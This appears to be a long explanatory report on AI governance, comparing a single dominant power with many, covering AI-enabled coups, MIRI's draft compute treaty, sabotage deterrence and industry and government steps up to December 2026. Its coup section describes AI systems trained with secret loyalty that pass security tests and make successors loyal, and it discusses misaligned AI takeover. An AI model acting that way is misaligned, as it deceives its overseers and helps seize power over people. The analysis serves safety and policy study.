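Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, concludes from research like this that alignment does not carry over from parts to wholes. Aligned agents can form a harmful group, and an aligned group can do harm once it meets other groups, institutions and changing incentives, so someone has to establish alignment again at every level. In predictive policing, for example, software can send more police to a district, the police then observe more crime there, and the software responds by sending still more. This loop can keep escalating even if the police accurately record what they see.

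Großmann is logically right, since one harmful group of aligned agents is enough to show that aligning the parts doesn't guarantee alignment of the whole. But one example doesn't show how often this happens or how severe it is. Großmann acknowledges that the studies cited in the paper define alignment differently and that none established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. An agent that ignores missed sepsis cases because they are outside its assignment may have a flaw that appears only when it works with other agents, and better training might remove it.

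The experiments provide little evidence about how likely a whole society is to fail. Srinivasan and colleagues chose goals that could not all be met at once, and Paliskara and colleagues deliberately made resources scarce. The tasks were short, and the agents were not restrained by courts, elections, long-standing reputations or people who complain when things go wrong, as real societies are. But real owners also have secrets and grudges, and some would gain from another's failure, which was not true of the nine agents working on the hospital software.

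Good rules can let separate agents do as well as one agent in charge, or better. With three added instructions, Opus 5 agents in the clinic went from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, well above the coordinator. Groups sharing a computing budget did better with a leader, and leaders told to rank jobs by value beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight, though not sixteen. But in each case the researchers could write the rules or appoint the leader themselves, and every agent had to work within the arrangement. Six companies in several countries would first have to agree on who could give their systems such instructions.

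## Would one dominant power be safer than many?

A single power ruling all six companies could decide who gives their systems instructions. It could also forbid dangerous projects, end races and stop one owner of AI from attacking another. But if it made a disastrous mistake or abused its position, nobody outside it could stop it.

### The case for one power

The most general argument for a dominant power comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one only by luck.

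His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes.
- Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
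- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

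Misaligned AI could be a black ball in two ways. If people could build a dangerous system at home, the few who want destruction would be enough to cause it, as with the cheap nuclear bomb in the thought experiment Dynomight borrowed. If only a few states or companies could build one, competition might push them to take a risk they would all rather avoid. Bostrom imagines Manhattan Project scientists finding a 1 percent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needing ten more years of study to be sure. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

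A power without rivals could take the ten years, because a developer that can't lose the race gains nothing by skimping on safety. This is probably the best argument for a single power if alignment is difficult.

Rival states might agree to wait once they saw the danger, but the Cold War is a discouraging precedent. Both superpowers understood the threat of nuclear war and could have greatly reduced it by giving up most of their weapons, which might also have saved more than $10 trillion. Instead they built up about 70,000 warheads, and decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. A world authority could have ordered the weapons dismantled and sent inspectors to make sure nobody rebuilt them.

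Changing people's motives is a weak substitute for this kind of authority. Suppose devastating civilization with some new weapon could take anywhere from one to 100,000 attackers, with each order of magnitude equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers then helps only if the number required falls between the new total and the old one, which has a probability of log₁₀2 ÷ 5, or about 6 percent. Bostrom similarly estimates that halving the number of willing attackers would reduce this kind of risk by 5 or 10 percent.

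### What surveillance would cost

If one person could destroy a city or start a deadly pandemic, police would have to catch attackers while they were still preparing. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings and alerts human officers to suspicious behavior. The officers can question the wearer, or send a drone or the police.

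If this cost about $140 per person per year, the annual total for eight billion people would be about $1.1 trillion. Bostrom puts that at less than 1 percent of world output and thinks savings on crime, courts and prisons would more than cover it.

The other drawbacks are harder to measure. Despots could use the system to prevent rebellions, and majorities could use it to suppress unpopular ways of life. People who knew they were always being recorded might become bland and cautious. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, that government might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

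Bostrom doesn't say whether the benefits would outweigh these drawbacks. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

Preventing misaligned AI might take much less surveillance. As long as training a dangerous system requires enormous numbers of chips, inspectors can watch data centers instead of people. If better algorithms let someone train one on a home computer, inspectors would have to watch homes too.

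Governments could also wait to introduce intensive surveillance until they saw a specific danger, but a complete system would take years to build, and the warning might come only days before an attack. Bostrom suggests that a state could build the system in advance and leave most of it unused. That would save time in an emergency, but the next government could also use the system, whatever its intentions.

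### How obedient AI could help a small group seize power

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building. If a coup needs the help of 100 people and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing or exposing it, the chance that all 100 go along is 0.6 percent. If AI does most of the work and the plotters need only five people, that chance rises to 77 percent. Real conspirators influence one another, so their choices aren't independent, but a plot that needs more people still has more ways to fail.

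In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, the research group Forethought described three ways AI could remove this obstacle:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI project trains a system to serve that person secretly. The system passes its security tests, armed forces adopt it, and it later helps carry out the coup. If it also helps to train its successors, it can make them secretly loyal too.
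- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking, persuading people and planning. They use it to gain power until they can stage a coup.

Solving intent alignment would make all of these methods more dependable for the plotters, because a general who replaced an army with AI could count on it never to mutiny. Without a solution, the AI might have plans of its own, and an attempted human coup could turn into an AI takeover.

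Forethought recommends that developers write and enforce rules against using AI for coups, check their systems for secret loyalties and give several independent groups access to the most advanced models. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

An AI could also refuse unlawful orders, but this wouldn't help much if a leader changed the law first. An AI with good values might still refuse, but then its developers' idea of good values could override an elected government's decisions.

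Most of these safeguards depend on people who don't answer to the same boss. Buying military AI from three suppliers gives little protection if one person controls all three. A world government could keep its courts, armed forces and suppliers separate, as democracies do, but if a faction captured them all, no other country could help the victims or take them in. A world of many powers has more places where someone could stage a coup, but a coup in one country wouldn't necessarily decide the future of the rest.

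Concentrating power could also attract the wrong people. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay on projects that the nonprofit Foresight Institute hopes to fund, warns that competition for control of a single dominant organization would favor the most ruthless candidates. Elections and term limits can reduce this danger, but only while the person in charge can't ignore them.

### Would people be safer among several AIs?

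The dominant power might be an AI instead of a person. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would probably be safer among several superintelligent AIs than under one, even if most of the AIs were misaligned. Suppose each AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10 percent chance of an aligned ruler. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can protect people's interests. People might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do.

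On average, aligned AIs hold a tenth of the power in both cases. With one AI this is a gamble on everything or nothing, and with many it is a fairly dependable tenth. So the argument depends on whether a tenth is enough to keep people safe. If the AIs are equally powerful and each is aligned or misaligned independently of the others, people's chances of having enough aligned AIs are:

| Share of AIs that must be aligned | 1 AI | 10 AIs | 100 AIs |
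|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 65% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 55% |
| 20% | 10% | 26% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |

A hundred AIs are much safer than one if people need five of them on their side, but much more dangerous if people need 20. Both comparisons assume that each AI turns out aligned or misaligned independently of the others. If all 100 used the same training method, they might all be aligned or all be misaligned, and the chance of having enough on people's side would be back to about 10 percent.

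Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could also become casualties of long wars between AIs. Suppose these wars have a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone, and people among many AIs face no other threat. Their chance of survival would fall to 10 percent, the same as under a single AI, after about 229 years. If each AI instead had a 90 percent chance of being aligned, people would have a better chance among many AIs for only about the first ten years. The argument for many AIs is therefore strongest when alignment is unreliable.

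If alignment were solved, the same reasoning would apply to the people giving the orders. A single obedient AI would be only as safe as its owner, and several would be safer only if the decent owners could restrain the others.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein set aside the possibility that people decide not to build power-seeking AIs at all. But a dominant power could be a human government that forbids superintelligence. If alignment is very hard, such a government may be the best outcome and a single ruling AI the worst, even though both count as unipolar.

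### One aligned AI as a single point of failure

Even an AI that seems aligned could be a dangerous ruler. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues call a single aligned AI a single point of failure in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026). If its alignment were slightly wrong, or the world changed in ways its training hadn't covered, there would be no backup, competitor or independent check.

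They expect such changes because people, institutions and other software adapt to a powerful AI once it is in use. In one of their scenarios, three AI services make fake restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables while hundreds of people can't get dinner. Each AI did what its designers asked, but its training predated the other AIs' responses.

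In another scenario, young radiologists learn from an AI's notes on scans, and experienced ones lose practice, so they catch fewer of the errors the AI misses. People governed by a single AI might similarly lose the ability to notice its mistakes, even if they kept the legal right to correct them.

Trivedi and colleagues also consider the argument for a single system, that several can race, collude or deadlock, and are harder to oversee. They accept that spreading power among many AIs guarantees nothing. But they think comparing one well-aligned AI with a poorly understood group of AIs is misleading, because the single AI would also have to deal with people and institutions that adapt to it.

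They point to the internet, immune systems and ecosystems, which usually survive the loss of a part because the rest keeps working. Suppose each of three AIs has an independent 10 percent chance of a serious failure. If it takes at least two failures to cause a catastrophe, the risk is 2.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single AI. If one failure is enough, the risk is 27 percent. More AIs make people safer only if the working ones can contain the one that fails.

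A dominant power could get some of this protection by running several different AIs, but its leaders could still make a mistake that nobody has the authority to overrule. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom uses this error to show how a hidden flaw can survive careful calculation. A dominant power could similarly approve a disastrous AI, even with the best intentions and no pressure from rivals.

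### Why outsiders might see an aligned AI as a threat

Outsiders might try to stop one project from becoming dominant even if they believed its AI was aligned. The 2023 essay *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argues that they would have good reasons to, because the builders are risking everyone's lives without asking and, if they succeed, the AI may reshape the world according to values that most people never chose. The essay compares this to drugging a short-sighted stranger and performing laser eye surgery on them, which would be wrong even if it worked.

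The essay asks readers to imagine being about to switch on an aligned AI. Each of the world's eight billion people, in turn, hears what the AI will do and may shoot the reader to prevent it. The essay predicts that the reader would be dead before the hundredth person's turn. This would be more likely than not if only about seven people in a thousand were willing to shoot.

A test that lets any one person veto a decision would rule out almost every important decision, so it is too strict for deciding what is right. It is more useful as a prediction, because several governments do have nuclear weapons. A government would also find it hard to be sure that a rival's AI was aligned. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that even a credible possibility of one project taking over could provoke a preemptive attack. The case for one dominant power therefore has to account for the danger of establishing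 it.

A commenter on *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* replied that the basic argument would apply to industrialization too. If Google built an AGI that did only what Google wanted, another company could sell one that did what its customers wanted, and people would buy that instead. The commenter thought it more reliable to make sure somebody offers the good product than to try to stop everyone from making a bad one.

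If AI improved gradually, selling aligned systems would avoid much of the problem of a single dominant power. Customers would keep their own values, and other countries could buy or build similar systems before anyone became dominant. But the essay was written mainly with a sudden takeoff in mind, in which the first AI takes over before a competitor can sell anything. Even in a gradual takeoff, a company could sell last year's system while privately using a much better one.

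The commenter accepted that AI differs from industrialization in one important way. Armies and police will need AI to keep up with others who use it, but an automated army could stage a coup if its AI were misaligned. A cautious country might therefore have good reason not to automate its army, and so be unable to defend itself against a reckless country that did. The commenter thought that developing AGI in that situation would be closer to aggression.

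### A few powers that check one another

Most proposals fall between one ruler and thousands of independent owners. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* mentions a few governments each running a national AI project, and groups of companies and nonprofits working on shared ones. A few national projects could watch one another more easily than thousands of owners could, and two could resist a third. But each government could still use its AI against its citizens, and the projects might race one another.

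Several governments could instead control one system together. Suppose each of five governments has a 10 percent chance of supporting an abusive order and a 10 percent chance of refusing a necessary one. If they decide independently, the results depend on how many must approve:

| Governments that must approve | Chance that an abusive order passes | Chance that a necessary order fails |
|---|---|---|
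| Any 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

One government acting alone would make each mistake 10 percent of the time, so requiring three of five to agree makes both mistakes less likely. Requiring all five to agree prevents nearly all abuse, but a single stubborn government can block an emergency response. Letting any one of them give orders is close to a world of separate powers, where each can act without a veto from the others.

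Allies would tend to vote together, which would make the benefits smaller than those in the table. The votes would also have to control the hardware. If every computer were in one country, its government could send soldiers to the data center and ignore the other four members. Members could make this harder by spreading the computers across several countries and designing the system so that no single site could run it alone.

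### An international project

States could also build advanced AI in one joint project. This would end the race among its members, who could then delay a dangerous system for as long as they agreed to. It would also reassure governments that would fear a single country's project, since their own staff would help run the joint one.

A joint project would still attract thieves and spies. A second team with a different alignment method could look for hidden flaws in the project's work without building a rival system. States outside the project might also race to catch up unless membership was worth more to them than independence.

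### A narrow authority

A more limited option is an authority that only prevents dangerous AI, while countries otherwise keep their own laws, economies and cultures. Bostrom's argument supports little more than this. He argues that the world needs to be able to stop actions that a very large majority strongly opposes, and to solve international problems where failure would devastate civilization. This doesn't require a world government that sets taxes or school curriculums.

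Bostrom also points out that, for his purposes, one superpower could provide this ability if it were strong enough to impose safety measures on the world in a sufficiently dire emergency. This arrangement would stay narrow only as long as the superpower chose to limit itself. A body that several states controlled together would be more likely to stay narrow, because its members could refuse to fund new activities or lend it their forces.

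An authority strong enough to close a great power's secret AI project could probably force that country to do other things too. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that large institutions often take on more and more tasks. An agency that began by banning systems that could escape human control might later ban systems that threatened its members' companies or helped their critics organize. Members could reduce this risk by defining precisely what the agency may ban, letting a court overrule it, and making its powers expire unless renewed. The agency should also avoid running the most powerful AI itself.

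A narrow authority would leave many other problems in place. For example, a government could still use permitted AI against its own people, and competing companies could still make most people economically unnecessary. Making the authority responsible for those problems too would make it more useful, but losing control of it would then be more dangerous.

The safest arrangement varies with how reliable alignment is, whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether people can trust whoever would rule:

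| Alignment | Easier to do | Likely ruler | Safest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Defend | Trustworthy | Many powers, by a small margin, because they can correct each other's mistakes |
| Reliable | Defend | Untrustworthy | Many powers, by a wide margin |
| Reliable | Attack | Trustworthy | One power, preferably with narrow authority |
| Reliable | Attack | Untrustworthy | A few powers that jointly control a narrow authority |
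| Unreliable | Defend | Trustworthy | Many powers that use different alignment methods, with a human authority to help contain failures |
| Unreliable | Defend | Untrustworthy | Many powers that use different alignment methods and defend themselves |
| Unreliable | Attack | Trustworthy | One human authority that forbids superintelligence |
| Unreliable | Attack | Untrustworthy | A ban that several states enforce together, although every option is dangerous |

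## Could governments stop dangerous projects without an aligned AI?

Governments that agreed to forbid superintelligence would not need an aligned AI to enforce the ban. They could inspect data centers, prosecute companies that broke the rules and cut off chip supplies to countries that refused to join. If this worked, they would have dealt with other people's misaligned AI before anyone had solved alignment, and researchers could work on alignment without racing anybody.

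Prevention is also easier if governments act early. A pivotal act requires a dangerously powerful AI, but inspections can start before one exists. Inspectors then only have to deal with people, whose data centers are hard to hide because they are large and use a lot of electricity. Once somebody has trained a dangerous system, governments must control who runs it as well as who trains the next one. MIRI now seeks a halt because it expects alignment to take too long, and Scher and colleagues there give this extra task as a reason not to wait.

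### MIRI's proposed agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty that starts with the United States and China. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could add members, and each could veto its decisions. A technical body would coordinate inspections and update the rules. In an emergency, its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

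The main limits apply to training, which the draft measures by the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform:

- **Up to 10²² operations.** Anyone may train a system without permission.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴.** The developer must show inspectors its code and data and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree before training starts.
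- **Above 10²⁴.** Training is illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they would ban training above a set number of operations. Their threshold is slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Under their proposal, people could keep using these models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

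To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft forbids anyone to keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Running efficiently, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and would need

10²⁴ / (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

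or two years, to reach the ban. Larger clusters get there much sooner, so inspectors would look for those first:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Target date for registering clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
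| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The draft's main text is stricter than this timetable, because it gives countries 120 days to move every cluster above the limit into declared facilities.

Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much power. One H100 chip uses about as much as an average American home, and 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. To find smaller sites, governments would rely on sales records, interviews, informers and police work. New chips are easier to track because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors.

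Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing AI models. Inspectors would use cameras, power readings and checks of the computers' work to make sure nobody was secretly training a new model. They could also require slow connections between chips, since today's training methods need much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors could not tell what a site was doing, its owner would have to switch the site off.

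### Why the agreement also limits research

A limit on computing power becomes less useful as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, few enough that its developer would no longer have to ask permission. Governments could lower the limits to match, but within two years they would be looking for clusters of two chips instead of 16.

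The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also bans work on better AI chips and on ways to train a system across many small sites. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. Governments would interview researchers, place auditors in some organizations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

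The original limits would last 30 years only if training efficiency rose by no more than about 17 percent a year. One discovery could use up much of that allowance. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A small group could look for the next such idea with ordinary computers, and inspectors might never notice.

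### Members that cheat and countries that refuse

Members could request an inspection of any suspicious site, up to 20 times a year in each country, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve each request unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies and on what it could infer from the refusal.

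Members could not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, take what the draft calls "Protective Actions". These include sabotaging the country's computers, seizing its chips and bombing its data centers. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and stop once the danger was over, and it could not annex the country's territory or change its government.

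This makes the agreement one of the few proposals that could stop a developer anywhere who refuses to cooperate. But only members promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, so enforcing the agreement against a nuclear-armed country that never signed could start a nuclear war.

A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It could still be attacked after leaving if it tried to build superintelligence. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this precedent and suggest that members could install switches to shut down each other's chips.

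### Where the agreement is weakest

Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, expose secrets to inspectors and give governments powers they could abuse, although they think an unrestricted race would concentrate power even more. They also admit that a country could break out of the agreement quickly, because the chips would still exist. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could make breaking out take a decade or more, but everyone would lose the benefits of today's AI.

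Hidden facilities are a serious problem for the agreement. Intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, but a secret site half that size could carry out a training run 100 times over the ban's threshold in about eight months. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for 20 to 200 such sites. A government hiding a site would still need to keep its builders and researchers quiet, and one whistleblower could expose the project.

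Because of AI progress since 2025, inspectors would probably have to check both training and what existing models were working on. Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because the AIs of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence very much, but METR has since attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Scher and colleagues warn that checking what existing models are working on could become very expensive or even impossible. Switching off every chip that inspectors couldn't check would be safer, but it would deprive people of services they already use.

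A different objection is that governments will not keep their promises. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls a moratorium without verification "toothless", because each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. It adds that armies want the dangerous abilities a moratorium would forbid. MIRI's draft addresses the first point by including both inspections and force, but it doesn't make armies want these abilities any less.

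### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers can restrain one another even without a treaty. A state that rushes to build superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and may be able to dominate everyone else. Its rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects this may decide not to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

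Solving alignment would not remove the threat of sabotage, since rivals would still fear an obedient system's owner.

A state could begin by spying on a project and secretly sabotaging it, such as by corrupting a system's training data or making its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack data centers or power stations, first with cyberweapons and then with missiles. Finally, it could attack or threaten things unrelated to AI.

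The standoff is stable only if each side's projects stay vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to protect large data centers, for example by burying them, which can take three to five times as long as ordinary construction. They also want governments to make clear what would provoke them, build data centers far from cities and keep chips away from terrorists. Inspections would let a state attack only the dangerous projects and spare ordinary AI services. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will eventually give way to the slow development of superintelligence under international supervision.

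In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis, who also helped draft the agreement, finds several weaknesses in this plan. The main one is that nobody can easily see when a rival has gone too far. Hendrycks has suggested attacking when thousands of AIs are doing AI research without people. That may leave very little time to act, and a state could approach this point so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that it will be harder for states to observe each other's progress than the plan assumes.

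Threatening sabotage to obtain inspections doesn't solve this problem. If a state needs the inspections to know when its rival has reached a certain point, it can't credibly threaten to attack at that point.

Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Stuxnet probably damaged only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers could restart training from a saved copy of the model. In war games Abecassis took part in, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides but never stopped them.

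Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it. Suppose finishing the project would cost $500 billion and the government values success at $10 trillion. If it would lose only the project to sabotage, continuing is worthwhile unless its rivals have more than a 95 percent chance of stopping it. To deter the government, its rivals would probably have to threaten something else it values, which brings them closer to war.

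Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that sabotage is useful even if it only slows a determined rival, because the rival must spend money on protection, which reveals its intentions.

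Wildeford is also skeptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja report that he and Oscar Delaney doubt that states could reliably identify their attackers and retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that their plan requires neither, because it depends on stopping a project in advance. But a state that blames the wrong country for an attack could still start a war.

MIRI's plan and deterrence have more in common than this dispute suggests. MIRI's plan keeps sabotage as a last resort, and Hendrycks and colleagues also want inspections. They differ mainly on when governments should act. Abecassis wants governments to act on chip production and large data centers, which outsiders can observe, even though this means giving up some useful AI. Deterrence could start without a signed agreement, but it offers less protection against a small developer that no government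 is watching.

### What governments and companies had done by December 2026

Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment and other projects (Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The announcement followed Amodei's September call for slower AI development (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, and it wants other companies to slow down (Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

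Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A company can use the time to improve its security and alignment, but its competitors don't have to wait.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on November 30 that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later by publishing his company's figures and offering to work with OpenAI. But he warned that companies could easily game the text-prediction measure, and that it would push them toward more reinforcement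 learning, which it doesn't capture.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals from members of the US Congress, each of which would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A review at that stage would come too late if the model escaped or somebody stole it during testing. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

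After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. In September the two governments had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents. These steps resemble the start of the gradual route that Scher and colleagues outline, which begins with a joint declaration and secure communication between officials. Limits on training would come two stages later.

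Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

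| Measure | Whom it legally binds | Could it stop a developer who refuses? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay | Nobody | No |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Nobody | No, unless governments enforced them |
| Bills in Congress | Nobody yet | If passed, yes in the United States, but generally not abroad |
| US-China talks | Nobody | No |
| Paris Call | Nobody | No |

So if one of the five rivals had decided in early December 2026 to train a dangerous system, none of these measures would have stopped it. The bills could change this for American companies, but they would help with a company in China only if China passed similar laws or the two governments agreed on common ones.

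### How long would prevention have to last?

MIRI's agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last decades, although even five years could reduce the risk substantially. Before the halt ends, they would want alignment researchers to have a record of solving problems over several years and to agree on methods that work for superintelligence. They would also want strong protection against misuse and a single development project that the whole world could monitor. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

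The halt might collapse before researchers solved alignment. If they have a 5 percent chance of solving it each year, and the halt has a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year, they have about a 71 percent chance of solving it in time. If cheaper training and hidden chips raise the yearly chance of collapse to 5 percent, their chance of success falls to about 49 percent. A government that suspected a secret project might also abandon the agreement and build superintelligence itself, so even a false alarm could end the halt.

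If researchers solved alignment during the halt, governments could let developers train more powerful systems, but they would still have to make sure that everyone used the new method correctly. The inspectors could adapt rules they already enforced. For example, the list of approved training techniques could become a list of approved alignment methods, and a developer would have to show that it was using one before starting a large training run. Governments would also have to keep tracking chips and looking for secret sites.

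Stopping dangerous projects would get harder every year if governments allowed AI research to resume. If a dangerous system took 10,000 chips to train when the halt ended, and the number needed fell to a third each year, 16 chips would be enough in less than six years. By then, either aligned systems would have to be able to protect people from a misaligned one, or governments would have to keep restricting the research that reduces the number of chips needed.
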